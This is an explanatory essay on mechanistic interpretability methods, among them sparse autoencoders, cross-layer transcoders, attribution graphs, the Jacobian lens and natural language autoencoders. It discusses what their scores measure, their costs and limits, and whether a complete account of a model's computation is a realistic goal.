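Suppose the normal loss is 2, zeroing the layer raises it to 12, and replacing the layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The autoencoder recovers 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2%. But a model that has reached a loss of 2.18 may need much more training to reach 2. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with training compute because zeroing this layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

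The result covers only one layer of GPT-4. The rest of the model ran normally, and the autoencoder does not show how earlier layers computed the features or how later layers used them. Adding features reduced the reconstruction error, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, and larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same error.

An autoencoder can have too many features. If the number were unlimited, it could give every possible activation a separate feature. It would reconstruct activations perfectly but explain nothing, because it would be a lookup table.

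### Replacing the MLP layers

To find out how a model computes its features, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders. A transcoder learns to predict what an MLP layer will output from what goes into it, using a few active features at a time, so it can take over the layer's work. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

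$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In this formula, $a^{\ell'}$ lists how active the features of layer $\ell'$ are, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best version had 10 million features, and its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The original completed the test prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

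A stand-in that gives the same output as the original half the time is a weak basis for explaining any particular answer. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's, and they copy the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original run. The corrected model's output is then identical to the original's by construction. This match is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes would make the outputs match even if the features were useless.

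The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Because attention and rescaling are fixed, the input to each feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges.

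Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. A diagram small enough to read can therefore leave out much of what the method found.

### What the scores are shares of

Completeness is one of two scores that measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. To calculate them, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1. They then add up the influence along paths of every length:

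$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Here $A$ is the table of rescaled edges, $A^2$ covers paths with two steps, and so on.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that come from tokens or features rather than errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. If a path has five steps and errors supply 10% of the input at each step, completeness is 90%, but the replacement score is only $0.9^5$, or 59%.

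In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. Path length probably explains much of why the replacement scores differ so much more than the completeness scores. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Raising 0.80 to the power of 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power of 3.7 gives 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores.

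Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the steps the model takes. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. If the model builds up the signal in stages, the cross-layer graph describes it less accurately, even though it has the better score.

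Smaller models have produced higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. A high score doesn't guarantee that the replacement model behaves like the original. In a joint replication by five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, one team trained a GPT-2 transcoder further to match the model's output probabilities. The mismatch fell by about 40%, but the replacement score fell too, from 0.723 to 0.705.

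These scores don't distinguish shallow mechanisms from deep ones. A feature for the word "Dallas" counts as explained, just as a feature for the state of Texas does. If a model answered entirely from memorised word pairs and the transcoder had a feature for each pair, both scores could be 100%.

The scores are not shares of the answer's logit either, because absolute values ignore whether a feature raises or lowers the logit. If one feature adds 5 to the logit and another subtracts 4, they have 56% and 44% of the influence, although the second makes the answer less likely.

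### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The best-known attribution graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or simply associates Dallas with Austin. The graph shows both: "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to raise the score of "Austin", and "Dallas" features also have direct positive connections to "Austin" features.

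The researchers tested the two-step route in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that aren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the two-step route can override the direct one. But the researchers set the strength of the California features, so the result doesn't show how the routes compare in a normal run.

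Lindsey and colleagues highlight both routes without giving either a share. The edges into the "Austin" logit do add up, so one could divide that logit between them. Suppose the two-step route contributes 3 and the direct route 1, which gives them shares of 75% and 25%. What happens when a researcher removes one of them depends on how much the rest of the network favours the nearest rival answer:

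| Rival's advantage from other features | Austin's lead with both routes | Lead without the two-step route | Lead without the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 (still right) | 3 (still right) |
| 2 | 2 | -1 (wrong) | 1 (still right) |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | -2.5 (wrong) | -0.5 (wrong) |

The shares of the logit are the same in every row. But if a route is judged by whether the answer stays the same without it, neither route matters in the first row, only the two-step route matters in the second, and both matter in the third.

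The two routes also may not differ in kind. The direct route looks like an association between words that often occur together. The two-step route is deeper in one respect, because it uses Texas, which the prompt never mentions. But each step could be a stored association, one linking Dallas to Texas and another linking Texas and "capital" to Austin. The California experiment shows that the second step works for more than one state, but a lookup table of capitals would give the same result.

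### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. For nearly every prompt they investigated, the model used several mechanisms in parallel, as it did in the Dallas example.

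This success rate would make it very hard to estimate a share for the whole model. Suppose researchers took 400 random prompts from ordinary use, understood 100 of the graphs, and judged that 60 of those answers depended mainly on an internal model. The true share could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 300 answers did, to 90%, if all of them did. The researchers couldn't assume that the 300 resemble the 100, because a simple mechanism is probably easier to recognise in a graph than a complicated one.

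### Reading larger models in 2026

More recent work covers more capable models but describes less of the computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeats key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds words that a model is ready to produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how small changes in the activations affect the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

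$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and converting the result to logits gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

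On 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, the exchange produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is good evidence that the models often use the unstated step. In the remaining cases, the model may have used a direct association, or the lens may have found the wrong direction for the concept, so the 70% isn't the share of answers that depend on the step.

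The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can describe. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, but it has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In a test with 90 prompts, the researchers used another method to find the direction for each intermediate concept, then split that direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping only the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping only the second, which had most of the variance, did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when they prevented the swap from affecting the J-space. Measuring these representations by their share of variance would therefore have greatly understated their role.

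The same study comes close to sorting a frontier model's computation into two kinds. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers conclude that flexible reasoning depends on the J-space, while more automatic processing can bypass it.

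This division doesn't match the one between internal models and shallow statistics. Breaking lines of text at the right width requires the model to keep track of how many characters it has written, yet this task also bypassed the J-space. An automatic process can therefore use a representation of something that word frequencies don't reveal.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a second Anthropic method, which translates activations into prose. One copy of a model learns to describe a list of activations in words, and another learns to rebuild the activations from the description. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals at one layer.

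The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. The 60% to 80% figure may also overstate how much the descriptions explain. The second copy has the same early layers as the model it is rebuilding, so if a description resembles the original text closely enough, the copy could recompute many of the activations by reading it. A good reconstruction would then show that the description conveys what the model was reading, but not how the model processed it.

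| Method | What it describes | Most capable or largest model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Nearly all the weight matrices | A four-layer model with 67 million weights |
| Cross-layer transcoder (Ameisen and colleagues) | All MLP layers, with attention fixed | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Per-layer transcoders (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | MLP layers, one at a time | Gemma 3 27B |
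| Sparse autoencoder (Gao and colleagues) | Activations at one layer | GPT-4 |
| Jacobian lens (*Verbalizable Representations*) | Activations that correspond to single words | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Activations at one layer | Claude Opus 4.6, with one result from Claude Mythos Preview |

Researchers have mostly studied the most capable models by examining what information their activations contain, while attempts to describe the computation itself have used smaller models.

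### Counting shallow features

If a description were complete, researchers could try to sort its features by depth. Gao and colleagues tested a technique that would help, in which a program looks for short runs of tokens, with gaps allowed, that predict when each feature is active. These patterns are much like the rules that Nguyen matched to models' outputs. For one feature, the pattern was right 97% of the time when it predicted activity, and it caught 56% of the cases in which the feature was active. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%. Researchers could call features like the first shallow and count them.

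The count would depend heavily on the autoencoder. In tests on GPT-2 small, token patterns described features best when the autoencoder had many features and few were active at once. The same model would therefore appear shallower or deeper depending on the settings the researcher chose.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a similar problem in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* when they compared transcoder features with ordinary neurons. They looked for the best detector of each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. A census of a model's transcoder features would therefore find many detectors for word pairs, the simplest kind of shallow statistic, while a census of its neurons would find almost none.

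Researchers also found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons. In the later layers of Gemma models, these copies produced 58% to 83% of all feature activity, with the highest figure in the largest model. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's computation less well. Some of them may therefore describe the transcoder better than they describe the model.

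Neurons also did well as a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues had found that keeping only the most active neurons works worse than using a transcoder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a small trained correction to the neurons' combined output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders. The neurons still reconstructed the activations less accurately, so some of the detail that transcoders reproduce seems to make little difference to what the model does.

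### Access and cost

Every method in the table needs a model's activations or weights. Outsiders can't get these for GPT-4 or Claude, so they can't check the results on the same models, but they have repeated the work on models with public weights. Users of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs by the time of the joint replication.

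Researchers need a model's training text as well as its weights, but few developers publish both. Without the text, nobody can count how often "Dallas" and "Austin" occurred together in it or check whether it included the test question. The Pythia and OLMo models have public training text, but they are much smaller than frontier models.

Training a cross-layer transcoder is expensive, but a large company can afford it. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, for the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version. They also assume more features and more training text for the larger model. Storage can be a bigger obstacle for small groups. Saving the activations from every layer of a 1-billion-weight Llama model for a billion tokens of text takes more than 130 terabytes, according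 to the joint replication.

Interpreting the graphs also takes a lot of researchers' time. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced researcher can usually understand the overall picture in a successful graph within one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments. At that rate, a sample of 400 prompts would take 400 to 800 hours, and most of the graphs would probably remain unclear.

### What the graphs leave out

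Attribution graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, which sometimes leaves out the most important step. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads the model to predict "Sally" again. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, so it leaves out how the induction head works. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed it copying the letter B but not how it identified the right date.

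*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and add these explanations to attribution graphs. This addresses the most obvious gap in the graphs, but it complicates them further when they were already hard to read.

Error nodes are a different problem because they aren't spread evenly. In one test, a user typed a request for malware in a deliberately garbled mix of upper- and lower-case letters, and Claude refused. Almost all the graph's nodes at the garbled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model recognised the request. A transcoder is likely to do worst on text unlike its training data, which is also where people most want to know whether a language model has an internal model to rely on.

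Graphs of single prompts can also obscure a general procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models doing addition represent numbers as a helix, but attribution graphs of addition show separate features for particular combinations of digits. According to the joint replication, transcoders may "shatter" such structures, and a graph is like a record of one run of a program. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how the model adds numbers in general. A tally based on such graphs would tend to make a general procedure look like a collection of special cases.

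Attribution graphs leave a larger gap when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Each graph explains one token, so an answer that follows 5,000 tokens of reasoning would need thousands of graphs. Averaging them would be misleading, because each token could come from a shallow mechanism while the text as a whole carries out a sound procedure. For example, after writing "Dallas is in Texas", a model only needs to complete "The capital of Texas is", and a simple association may be enough for that. If the model uses a calculator or runs a program, part of the procedure happens outside the network.

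### Whether to aim for a full account

Some researchers still want a complete description of a model. Ameisen and colleagues say the ultimate aim of circuit research is a set of "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". They accept that their own graphs, which each cover one prompt, fall short of this. Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 autoencoder paper, defended the larger goal in a 2025 essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

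The main argument for completeness is about safety, because a dangerous mechanism could be in whatever part of a model a method doesn't describe. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem in a model using their present tools would be only modest evidence that it is safe. Incomplete descriptions also limit estimates of how much behaviour comes from shallow statistics and how much from internal models, since a researcher who has described 60% of the influence on an answer can't say what kind of mechanism produced the other 40%.

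*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath likewise expect to need a mix of tools at different levels, as in biology, where doctors can treat diseases without a complete account of the cell. They argue that existing methods are good enough to answer many important questions.

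On this view, measuring how much of a whole model's behaviour comes from shallow statistics and how much from internal models may not be worth the effort. It would be more useful to ask whether a particular model uses a particular representation on one kind of prompt, as the spider experiment does. Defenders of full understanding can reply that someone has to think of the question first. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude represents a planned rhyme word at the end of the previous line, but nobody would have tested for one there without some reason to. The two approaches are largely compatible, because exploratory tools can suggest questions even when they describe only part of the model.

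A more fundamental criticism is that no readable account exists. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that neural networks are complex systems, so researchers can't expect to reduce their behaviour to a few simple mechanisms. They favour starting from large-scale patterns in a model's representations and working down. Some of Anthropic's own findings support the claim about complexity. Lindsey and colleagues write that faithfully describing the mechanisms behind even simple answers apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph.

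One reply is that large models can still contain compact structures, such as the J-space, a small part of the activations that controls much of the reasoning in the tests described above. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly count the J-space as a success for their approach, because the researchers found it by looking for a large-scale pattern rather than by assembling a complete circuit.

Another reply is that people may not need to be able to read the account. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it might eventually be enough for AI systems to understand the features. This would work particularly well for measuring shares of behaviour, because labels can be added up without anyone understanding the whole model at once. But the labels would have to be reliable, and the natural language autoencoders produce fluent descriptions of activations that can be wrong in their details.
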